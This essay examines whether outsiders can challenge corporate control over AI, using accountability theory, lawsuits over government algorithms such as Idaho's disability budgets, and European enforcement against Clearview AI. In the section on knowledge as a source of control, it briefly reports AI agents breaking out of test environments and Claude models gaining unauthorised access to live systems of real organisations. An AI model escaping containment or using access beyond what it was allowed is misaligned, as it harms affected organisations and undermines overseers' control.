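# Whether Outsiders Can Effectively Challenge Concentrated Corporate Control over AI

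## What concentrated control is and what counts as an effective challenge

A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI head most lists. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an analysis of global AI governance, observes that these private firms make many of the decisions with the widest effects (what to build, how fast, with which safeguards, when to release it). The companies also write the principles that shape how their models behave. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) calls the result a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to determine those principles.

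Governments still have some control over AI. US export controls on advanced chips limit who can obtain the hardware for training frontier models. But governments can quickly abandon such controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration added controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of certain advanced models, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

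Concentrated control here means the power of one person or a small group to make a company's main decisions without anyone else's consent. An outside party is anyone who is affected by a decision or responsible for overseeing it, but who does not make it, such as a regulator, a court, a minority shareholder, a user, or a resident near a data centre. Rank-and-file employees count too, since they work for the company but do not make its main decisions. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) uses a narrower category, "public stakeholders", who are external to the firm. The wider definition has the advantage of including people who may know what a company is doing before anyone else does.

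A challenge is a specific demand that whoever made a decision explain it, change it, reverse it or pay compensation for it. Plenty of opposition to AI doesn't meet this definition. Activists in San Francisco have put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in protest, but doing so makes no demand of anyone. A petition asking the California state agencies that issue the cars' permits to suspend those permits would be a challenge. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) used a similar definition in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 disputes. They included cases in which identifiable people made concrete demands of identifiable institutions, and excluded manifestos and scholarly critiques.

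### Four sources of control

Shareholders elect a company's directors, normally with one vote per share. With dual-class shares, founders keep a class that carries more votes per share than the class the public buys, so a founder can own a minority of the company and still win the votes. Meta's founder holds most of the company's votes. Cohen and Suzor give the example of Uber, where co-founder Travis Kalanick held super-voting shares, controlled three board seats and ran operations as chief executive for eight years. The board adopted measures that diluted his control only after a public-relations crisis in 2017, which followed a long run of scandals.

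Board seats matter separately from shareholder votes because directors can dismiss a chief executive, and because a company can let someone other than its investors fill seats. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls several seats. But a director's legal power can be weaker than it looks. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, investors pressed for his return and staff threatened to resign. The board reinstated him, and most of its members then left.

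Ownership of computing power and data is a third source. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more infrastructure. Usage data from those customers also improves later products. A firm can also set terms for others who depend on its infrastructure. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple, Amazon and Google removed the social media app Parler from their platforms over its part in coordinating the attack. These suppliers, rather than a court, made that decision. Having a choice of several AI models does not guarantee independence from such suppliers, since the models may all run on the same company's cloud.

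The last source, exclusive knowledge of what the systems do, is easy to underrate. Cohen and Suzor warn of arrangements that make AI firms the "sole narrators" of how their own systems operate. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. After OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents had broken out of their test environments, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic held the transcripts and decided to search them, whereas an outsider would first have had to know that there was something to ask for.

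The same people may hold all four kinds of control, or different people may hold each, but a remedy for one kind leaves the others in place. Abolishing super-voting shares would not give the public new information about how a model behaves, and a law that forced disclosure would not reduce the founder's votes. Even when a company publishes its claims, researchers without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to test them. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that companies now build the systems and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine the systems and issue warnings but have no authority to stop anything.

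None of this makes concentrated control wrongful in itself. Large firms can raise money, move fast and run reliable services, and Cohen and Suzor accept that dividing power slows decisions. For Marciniak, the danger arises when people need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and have no effective way to get a decision reviewed. On this account, a company's size matters less than whether people can get it to explain and review its decisions.

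### Contestation, accountability, exit and voice

The political scientist Robert Dahl treated contestation as a measure of how much real opposition officeholders face. The prospect of losing an election keeps incumbents attentive to voters. Dahl also thought that opposition needs organisations independent of the government and information that the government does not monopolise. These requirements apply to companies with little adjustment, but the electoral part does not, because only shareholders vote on who runs Google.

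Philip Pettit's version is easier to apply to other settings, because it gives people a role that does not depend on elections. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit 2002) distinguishes two things that citizens do. As authors, acting together through elections, they bring forward policies that the public has reason to want. As editors, acting singly or in groups, they object to decisions that serve a faction rather than the public. Pettit compares this second role to that of a newspaper editor, who has three kinds of control. She has interventional control when she rejects or rewrites an article, and inhibitory control when the writer tones it down in advance, expecting her reaction. She has virtual control over an article that she approves unchanged, because she could have stopped it.

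All three kinds of control have counterparts in disputes with AI companies. A court may block a release, a company's lawyers may drop a feature because they expect a lawsuit, and a regulator with the power to stop a model may review it and let it through. Only the court order leaves a clear public trace, so the other two kinds of control are hard to count and easy to exaggerate.

Pettit's theory is about governments, and part of it is hard to apply to companies. He requires that all sides accept some common stock of reasons as relevant, that decision-makers be open about what they do and why, and that people trust the forums that hear challenges. A minister has to claim that a policy benefits the public, but a company director can often answer that a decision benefits the shareholders, and that may end the argument. Frontier developers have narrowed this gap by writing the public interest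 into their mission statements, but a judge cannot apply a mission statement as a rule. Cohen and Suzor similarly argue that letting more people sue achieves little when there is no legal limit for a court to enforce.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences need not be legal penalties, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot enforce anything but can expose a failure to a parliament that can impose consequences. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the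 actor is only providing information.

Corporate transparency and consultation therefore both fall short of accountability on his definition. Publishing a document does not oblige anyone to defend it before a particular forum, and consultation gathers views before a decision but leaves the company free to ignore them. Interview studies that Cohen and Suzor cite found that commercial AI labs tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow questions, and seldom on what to build. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise argue that recording who approved a decision is only decorative if the record can change nothing.

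Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands": in a large organisation, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. When control is concentrated in one founder, outsiders know whom to challenge, but they may still struggle to make that founder face consequences.

People who dislike what an organisation does can also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit", and he called staying and complaining "voice". A user who cancels a subscription, an engineer who resigns and an investor who sells all exit, while a user who files a complaint uses voice. A challenge, in the sense above, is always voice, but exit often gives it force. In 2023, OpenAI's staff combined the two by threatening to resign unless the board met their demand. The threat is weaker when leaving is hard. Marciniak notes that a customer that has fitted its data, workflows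 and staff training to one provider may face heavy costs in moving to another. Leaving is even harder for a family living beside a data centre, who would have to sell their house.

### The four steps

The test for the cases in this reference is its own synthesis of these ideas, and none of the authors above proposes it in this form. An effective challenge passes four steps:

1. Information. The challenger learns what the company decided, and enough about how and why to dispute it.
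2. A hearing. Someone with authority over the decision considers the challenge and has to respond to it.
3. A binding decision. A court, a regulator or another body with the necessary power settles the demand in terms that the company must obey.
4. Implementation. The company does what the decision requires, and somebody other than the company can check.

Most accounts of accountability have three steps, which *An Interactionist View of Accountability* lists as explanation, then debate and judgement, then consequences. The four-step test splits the end of that sequence in two because there can be a large gap between a ruling and its execution. Pi and colleagues similarly advise campaigners to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs sustained pressure after the first victory. The steps also need not come in order. In a US lawsuit, discovery (when each side can compel the other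 to hand over documents and testimony) comes after the plaintiff has gone to court, and it may produce most of the information.

A challenge can pass three steps, obtaining information, a hearing and a ruling, and still change little. In a hypothetical case, a company sells landlords a model that scores prospective tenants. A tenants' association suspects that the model marks people down for gaps in their employment, and the company confirms it under a disclosure law. A regulator holds a hearing at which the association's statistician questions the company's engineers, then gives the company ninety days to stop offering a model that uses employment gaps. The association could fairly call the order a victory, and the company puts a corrected version on sale by the deadline. But the landlords already have the old version under five-year contracts, the order does not mention existing customers,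 and the regulator has no budget for inspections. A year later, nine in ten landlords still run the old model, and the same applicants are still looking for housing.

The test covers only challenges that somebody made, so it misses anything a company refrained from doing because it expected a challenge. Bovens and Pettit both regard such anticipation as a real effect of accountability. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise a similar caution about counting how often someone has stopped an AI system. They would rather count how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was necessary.

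### Levels of outcome

Even a fully implemented decision may affect only one person. Pi and colleagues sort outcomes into individual, system and structural levels. In the tenant-scoring example, the company might apologise to one applicant and correct her score, which is an individual outcome. At the system level, it might remove employment gaps from the model for every applicant. At the structural level, the legislature might forbid any vendor to use employment gaps, which would bind competitors that were not party to the dispute.

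A challenge at a higher level does not always produce a better result. Someone who has lost a flat needs a flat, which a new statute two years later does not provide. But relief for one person can leave a faulty system running for everyone else, and changing one system can leave the conditions around it unchanged. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) gives the example of Kentucky, which withdrew an error-prone automated system for detecting welfare fraud. The wider automation of social work remained, as did the loss of skill among the people who had once done that work using their own judgement.

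### Did the challenge cause the change?

A company may change course because a product loses money, a rival releases something better, an engineer finds a cheaper method, or an insurer objects. If it drops a feature a month after a protest, the protest may have caused the decision, hastened it, or merely preceded it. Pi and colleagues list an institution's own calculation of costs and benefits, and the alternatives open to it, among the factors that shape outcomes. Pressure can change that calculation by making a practice harder to defend, but it may also be credited with a decision the company would have made anyway.

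The question is harder when several challengers act together. Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments, many of them wrongly. Its exposure involved direct complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistle-blower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, several Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission. Cohen and Suzor cite this as evidence that many channels work better than one, which seems right. But the case does not show which channels were indispensable, or whether any two would have been enough.

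The participants' own accounts are of limited help because campaigners have an interest in claiming credit, and executives have an interest in denying that they gave in, since admitting it invites more demands. Court orders that specify the change and internal documents that show what the company planned before the challenge are better evidence. Comparison with competitors can also help. If firms that faced no protest dropped the same feature in the same month, a commercial or technical explanation becomes more likely.

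Judging a lawsuit only by the court's ruling can also understate its effect. A lawsuit can fail in court and still force the release of documents that persuade a legislature to act, or cost so much to defend that the company quietly abandons the practice.

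## Government algorithms: disability care, teachers' jobs and exam grades

Public agencies were using formulas to set benefits, judge employees and award grades well before chatbots existed. Some of the resulting disputes have lasted long enough to show what happens after the challenger wins in court. An unusually well-documented example is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a lawsuit that disabled adults in Idaho began in January 2012. The plaintiffs have won most of the important rulings, but the state has still not replaced the formula they sued over.

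### Idaho's budget formula

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for home care for Idaho adults whose developmental disabilities would otherwise qualify them for an institution. This home-care programme had about 3,600 participants when Judge B. Lynn Winmill described it in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). Each year the state's Department of Health and Welfare gives every participant a budget, and the participant has to plan services within it.

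An assessor visits, fills in a six-page form on needs such as feeding, mobility and nursing, and types the answers into a program that is essentially a spreadsheet. The program starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff in 2011–12, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach the final figure. The program is far simpler than a modern AI model, and anyone with the list of amounts could check the calculation by hand.

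In July 2011 the department sent participants notices of reduced budgets that did not explain the reductions. The lawsuit alleged cuts of up to 40 per cent, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The department said that the reasons were trade secrets and refused to disclose the formula, as the plaintiffs' lawyers recount in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, from the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties organisation. The state later offered to show the budget information to the 12 residents then suing if they kept it confidential, the Associated Press (2016) reported. They refused the offer, which would not have helped the thousands of other people whose budgets came from the same formula.

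A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, and a state agency that sets disability budgets has no competitors. The trade secret claim therefore seemed weak, but it still took up the plaintiffs' time. Eppink (2023), in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, told a US Senate committee that the families he had helped for over a decade gained access to the algorithms only through litigation.

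### Due process as a ground of challenge

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process of law, which broadly means notice of the reasons and a fair chance to answer them. Courts treat benefits that a person already receives as property. To decide how much process a case requires, they weigh three factors from a 1976 Supreme Court decision, *Mathews v. Eldridge*:

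- what the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- what that safeguard would cost the government.

This suited people who could not see the formula, because they did not have to prove what their budgets should have been, only that the notices gave them no way to find out why the budgets had fallen. Pi and colleagues say the plaintiffs reframed their case around due process once secrecy had blocked direct scrutiny. The court's history of the case suggests a smaller change, since the plaintiffs had complained about inadequate notices from the start. The court accepted the argument, stopped the cuts, ordered the department to make specified budget documents available, and rejected two successive drafts of a new notice. A federal appeals court upheld the injunction in 2015.

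The plaintiffs then used the documents to attack the formula itself. To build it, the department had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The department argued that 733 were enough for statistical significance. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones and poor quality control.

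The department's staff estimated that the formula gave an inadequate budget to 10 to 15 per cent of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. When staff had reconsidered budgets by hand, they had raised 62 per cent of them. That figure probably overstates the error rate, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for reconsideration. But the department had since abolished reconsideration, and it had never checked how many budgets were too low. A manager testified that the department had always meant to test the formula regularly and had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

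Participants could still appeal, but few could do so alone. One of two managers reviewed the file and could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety", which no regulation defined. The managers gave no reasons for refusals. A hearing officer could then send the case back but could not change the budget. Some 859 participants had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them, and the department did not pay anyone to prepare their appeals. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that such a person could appeal if nobody volunteered to help, the manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything." The state's internal procedure therefore failed the hearing step, even though it included a hearing.

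Participants also could not use their scored assessment booklets as evidence. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, owned the copyright and said that copying would cause it substantial losses and let people rehearse their answers. Winmill took the concern seriously but found that the risk of error outweighed it. A few points on the assessment could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and nobody could prove a scoring mistake without the scores. He proposed disclosing only the necessary pages, under a protective order.

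In March 2016 he ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of property arbitrarily. He told the department to define "health and safety", give reasons for refusals, and find each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the formula, so he left the department and the plaintiffs' lawyers to work that out together.

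### A settlement without a new formula

The parties settled before trial, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new budget formula, which it aimed to finish within 24 months. Until the formula was ready, people could keep an earlier budget if it was higher. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* tells participants that their budgets will stay at the highest level they have received since July 2011.

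The department missed the target, and then missed the June 2022 deadline that the court set in December 2020. It had chosen a new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale (SIS-A), from a private association, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. In late 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for people whose budgets fell to be allowed to see the assessors' scoring manual. The association refused, although it was selling the manual on its website with no evident check on who bought it.

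In *Memorandum Decision and Order (Dkt. 577)* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2023), Magistrate Judge Candy Dale sided with the plaintiffs and declined to let the department withhold the manual. Without it, she wrote, the assessment was a "black box", and a participant could not cross-examine an assessor who claimed to have applied it correctly. By then the association had given notice that it would not renew its contract, so the state had lost the tool on which the remedy depended. The association also told the department that it would not let participants have the manual under any circumstances.

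It is hard to say who should have foreseen this. A working group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers had compared three assessments before the department picked the SIS-A, and apparently no one in the group anticipated a dispute over the manual. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill found the department's choice reasonable but blamed it for deciding on its own to wait until the conditions federal officials had attached to pandemic funding expired. Those conditions would have meant running the old and new assessments side by side, and the department did not look for money to run both or ask the court for more time.

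The judge held the department in contempt, though he thought it was a close call. He imposed a modest penalty, requiring the department to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring. He refused to change the interim budget rules because he thought doing so would further delay the new formula. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" of this kind.

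By then the court had appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides carry out an agreement and reports to the judge. In September 2025 the state was still holding public sessions on how to select an assessment, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described the department as "back to square one" in January 2026. It also described how legislators could save money by taking back funding they had provided for new services in 2022, because the new formula they had expected had not arrived. Combined with a general cut, this would leave some care providers with rates 10 per cent lower than before September 2025.

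The plaintiffs obtained information, a hearing and a binding decision, but the fourth step, implementation, has been mixed. The interim rules have protected existing budgets for years, which matters a great deal to people who need help eating or washing. But people who joined the programme later have no pre-2011 budget to fall back on, and the formula the court found arbitrary in 2016 still has no replacement.

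### Houston and Arkansas

| Scheme | People affected | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho disability budgets | About 3,600 participants in 2016 | Notices in 2011; no replacement by early 2026 | Nothing yet; a court ruling and settlement protect existing budgets |
| Houston teacher scores | A district of roughly 12,000 teachers | Lawsuit from 2014 to 2017 | A settlement, after a judge sent the due process claim to trial |
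| Arkansas home care | Nearly half of recipients lost hours | 2016 to 2018 | A state court struck down the rule behind the algorithm |
| England's exam grades | Almost 40 per cent of A-level grades fell below teachers' assessments | Four days in August 2020 | The government accepted teachers' grades |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Tens of thousands of parents | Mid-2000s to 2019 | Press and parliamentary investigation; the cabinet resigned in 2021 |
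| Australia's Robodebt | More than 400,000 people | 2015 to 2019 | A test case that the government conceded, alongside a class action |

Houston's school district used EVAAS, a commercial product that estimates each teacher's contribution from pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company that owned EVAAS kept its method secret, and Pi and colleagues record that this initially prevented the teachers from reviewing it. After the teachers and their union sued, their expert got far more access to the code than any individual teacher would have had, but still could not reproduce the scores.

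In 2017 a federal judge let the due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores for mistakes. He dismissed the separate claim that the method was too irrational to be lawful. He also let the company keep its code secret, reasoning that an agency that could not use a secret algorithm fairly should give up the policy. The district settled within months and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

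Houston could do this easily because head teachers could still observe lessons and judge staff in other ways. But Idaho has to divide a care budget among thousands of people by some method, so its court could not simply order the state to stop.

Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement in home-care decisions with an algorithm that sorted people into groups and assigned each group a number of weekly hours. State officials defended the change as more objective and pointed to recipients whose hours had gone up. They offered adjustments to individual plaintiffs but resisted any change to the system. They also argued that people had to exhaust the agency's appeals before going to court, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument. Evidence in the litigation showed that the software mishandled conditions including cerebral palsy.

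A judge finally struck the scheme down in 2018 because the state had adopted it without giving the public proper notice of the change, a ground unrelated to the algorithm's accuracy. An agency that loses this way can adopt a similar system by following the correct procedure. Arkansas moved to a different algorithmic assessment the following year, although this time advocates knew what to look for.

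### Four days in August

England cancelled its 2020 school-leaving exams because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank pupils within each subject. For most classes, its algorithm used the rankings and the school's past results to assign grades, so a strong pupil at a school with weak results could lose a grade. Grades in small classes depended more on the teachers' estimates, and this tended to favour private schools.

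Results came out on Thursday 13 August. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called them "robust" and "dependable". Students protested over the weekend, and on Monday the government dropped the algorithm and accepted the teachers' grades.

Pi and colleagues attribute quick reversals of this kind to visible harm, a clear link to one institution's decision, and an alternative that was easy to adopt. This case had all three. Hundreds of thousands of students received results on the same morning, and some lost university places within hours. Several exam boards issued the grades, but they all used the algorithm of one regulator, which answered to Parliament and was carrying out the education secretary's policy. The exam boards already had the replacement grades on file. Scotland had made the same reversal two days before the English results, so ministers also knew it could be done.

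The alternative also caused problems, since teachers had graded generously and universities had to find room for many more students. There had been warnings before those four days. The Royal Statistical Society had offered expert help in the spring, but its statisticians objected to the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual wanted them to sign. A parliamentary committee raised concerns about bias in July, but the plan did not change. When the results appeared, students did not need access to the code, because they could compare their grades with the ones their teachers had expected.

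### Contesting one at a time

Parents in the Netherlands and welfare claimants in Australia received repayment demands individually, often for debts from years before, and many assumed they had made a mistake themselves.

The Dutch tax authority accused parents of childcare-benefit fraud over errors as small as a missing signature, and reclaimed whole years of payments, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Its risk-scoring system treated foreign and dual nationality as warning signs. Parents appealed, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that families who only partly met the conditions could lose the entire benefit. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017. The wider crackdown ended only after a lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament connected the cases. A parliamentary inquiry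 reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

In Australia, claimants often won their individual hearings over Robodebt, but the scheme continued. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. People with irregular work could appear to have under-reported their income, and had to find old payslips to prove otherwise. From 2017, members of the review tribunal began to rule that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal these decisions, and they were not public, so other claimants could not learn from them. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court, officials recalculated her debt as zero before a judge could decide whether the method was lawful.

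A second test case forced the concession in November 2019. The government later promised to refund about A$720 million and settled a class action.

When an agency loses an isolated complaint, it can cancel that person's debt and keep using the same calculation for everyone else. Idaho's plaintiffs avoided this because the court let 16 of them represent everyone in the programme, so its rulings applied to the whole group. They also had lawyers who could work on the case for four years before the court ordered the state to pay $400,234 in fees.

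### What does not carry over to companies

The Idaho and Houston plaintiffs relied on a constitutional right that binds governments but not private companies. If an AI company withdraws a model or closes a user's account, the user is entitled to notice or a hearing only if a contract or statute requires it. The US law that let Idaho's plaintiffs recover their legal fees covers particular civil rights claims and doesn't apply to most disputes between a customer and a software company.

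Freedom-of-information laws also apply to public bodies. People can use them to obtain documents that a company has filed with an agency, but the US federal law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites public registers of AI systems in Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam, and calls such measures "weak" democratic control because they cover only the government's own use of AI. Oversight of a private developer's internal decisions would require "strong" democratic control, which extends to AI outside the state.

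Companies have no close equivalent to ministerial responsibility either. A minister answers to a parliament that can bring down the government, whereas a chief executive answers to directors and shareholders. But ministerial responsibility is less demanding than it sounds. England's education secretary kept his job in 2020 while the head of Ofqual stepped down, and the Dutch prime minister who resigned over the benefits scandal led the next government.

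Legislatures can create similar rights against private firms. Since 1970 the US Fair Credit Reporting Act has let people see the information credit bureaus hold on them and dispute mistakes, which the bureaus must then investigate. Without such a law, trade secrecy is a stronger defence for a company than it was for Idaho, because a company has real competitors and its challengers have no constitutional right to weigh against its claim to secrecy. Pi and colleagues note that UnitedHealth, a private insurer, resisted broad access to its algorithm in a class action in which customers relied mainly on discovery.

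Due process can still affect a developer that sells to the state. An essay in The Regulatory Review makes this connection through a case about pencils, in which a federal appeals court ruled for an importer after customs officials relied on confidential business information that they would not show it. The same reasoning could stop an agency from citing a contractor's confidentiality to withhold information. But such a ruling binds the agency, not the contractor. In Idaho, no judge ordered the association to publish its manual, and it was free to keep the manual private and withdraw. An AI supplier could do the same unless its contract required disclosure.

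## Regulators across borders: Clearview AI and Italy's order against ChatGPT

A foreign company can avoid a regulator by leaving the country, much as the association that published Idaho's assessment ended its contract with the state. Whether it leaves depends partly on how much business it would give up. European privacy regulators acted against two American companies in 2022 and 2023. Clearview AI, which sells a search engine for faces, has ignored most of the orders against it, while OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of an order from Italy.

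### Fines that Clearview has not paid

Clearview, a New York company, collects photographs from public websites, and its software turns each face into a string of numbers. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared. The company was largely unknown to the public until the New York Times described it in January 2020. It now claims to have more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

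The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for handling personal data and sets stricter conditions for biometric data such as faceprints. It also applies to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. EDRi's *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data* reports that noyb, Privacy International and two other groups filed coordinated complaints against Clearview in May 2021. Five national regulators later fined the company, including Britain's, which enforces a near-copy of the GDPR.

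| Country | Date of decision | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022, announced in March | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in April 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024, announced in September | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if violations continued |

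The four EU regulators' penalties total €95.7 million, excluding any further Dutch penalties. Several regulators also ordered Clearview to delete data. In May 2023, Austria's regulator found violations and ordered the company to erase the complainant's data. *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, lists no fine.

In 2023, a spokesperson for the French regulator confirmed that Clearview had paid none of its French penalties, according to *France privacy watchdog fines Clearview again for failing to comply*, a TechCrunch report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. There is no public sign that the company has paid its other fines. According to noyb, Clearview never challenged the EU decisions, and the regulators have found no way to enforce them. When the Dutch fine became public, Clearview replied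 that it was not subject to the GDPR and called the decision "unenforceable", Tech Monitor reported.

Clearview has so far been right, at least about enforcement. It says it has no office or customers in the EU, so a regulator there has no bank account to freeze or contracts to interrupt. Collecting a fine in the United States would require an American court's help, and New York's law on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties. Even with a French office, Clearview might not have been able to pay €20 million. A retired judge who mediated an American lawsuit against the company attested that it could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars.

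Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch regulator warned that any Dutch organisation using it would break the law. These measures protect Europeans from searches by their own police, but they also remove customers that Clearview might have changed its practices to keep. Photographs of Europeans are still useful to its customers elsewhere.

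European authorities may find it easier to penalize Clearview's managers than to collect money from the company. The Dutch regulator said it would examine whether it could fine the managers personally. On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, Reuters reported in *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Some privacy violations are crimes in Austria, and noyb argues that a successful case could expose executives to jail, particularly if they travel to Europe. However, prosecutors may decline to act on the complaint.

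### Rulings on jurisdiction in Britain and Canada

Clearview did contest the British fine. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's clients were foreign law enforcement and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision on 6 October 2025. As the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains, the judges decided three points:

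- Automatically collecting and sorting data for later use in profiling people can count as monitoring their behaviour, even if no human is watching.
- The law also covers a company whose data handling is related to monitoring by someone else, such as a police client.
- The exemption for state activities does not extend to a private company merely because it serves foreign states.

Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. The company argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Privacy International, which has intervened on the regulator's side, says that Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities. In its written submission, the group contends that the argument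 about Clearview's clients is therefore irrelevant if Clearview itself did the monitoring, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

A win for the regulator would not end the case, because the Upper Tribunal sent it back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified. That question was still open more than four years after the regulator issued both.

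A Canadian court has taken a firmer legal position but has no better means of enforcing it. Clearview supplied the Royal Canadian Mounted Police until 2020, then left the country during an investigation. In 2021 British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop collecting residents' images and delete those it had. The province's Court of Appeal upheld the order on 18 February 2026. *Beyond BC* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BLG, notes that the province's law can apply even to a company that has stopped doing business there.

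Clearview had argued that it could not stop its software from collecting images of British Columbians or remove the images it already had. The judge answered that the company had complied in Illinois, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*.

### What Illinois obtained from the same company

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires most private companies to get written consent before they collect a person's faceprint. People can sue under the law without waiting for a regulator, and can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Clearview's database held millions of Illinois faces, so the company could in theory have owed far more than it was worth. A French fine is hard to enforce in New York, but American states must generally enforce each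 other's court judgments.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and groups representing sex workers, immigrants and survivors of abuse sued under the act in 2020. On 11 May 2022 a court approved a settlement that permanently bars Clearview from giving most private businesses and individuals nationwide access to its database. As the ACLU explains, the settlement also stopped sales to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and required the company to let residents opt out.

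The settlement has large gaps. Clearview can still serve banks, which the Illinois law exempts, and can sell companies its matching software without the photographs. It admitted no liability and paid $250,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees. Its chief executive said at the time that he had no plans to offer the database to anyone but government agencies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clearview AI agrees to limit sales of its facial recognition database*. The settlement made permanent a retreat from private customers that litigation had probably already caused. In May 2020, while facing an earlier Illinois lawsuit, Clearview had told a court that it was cancelling those customers' accounts.

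The Illinois plaintiffs also accepted less than the European regulators demanded. Their settlement restricted who could buy searches, whereas several of the European orders would have required Clearview to delete its photographs of a whole population. American government agencies, the company's main customers, could keep using the database.

A separate class action sought money for people across the country. Because Clearview could not pay much cash, the settlement offered the class the equivalent of a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at a January 2024 valuation of $225 million. The class would collect if Clearview went public or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake, or demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. The settlement put no new limits on the company's business.

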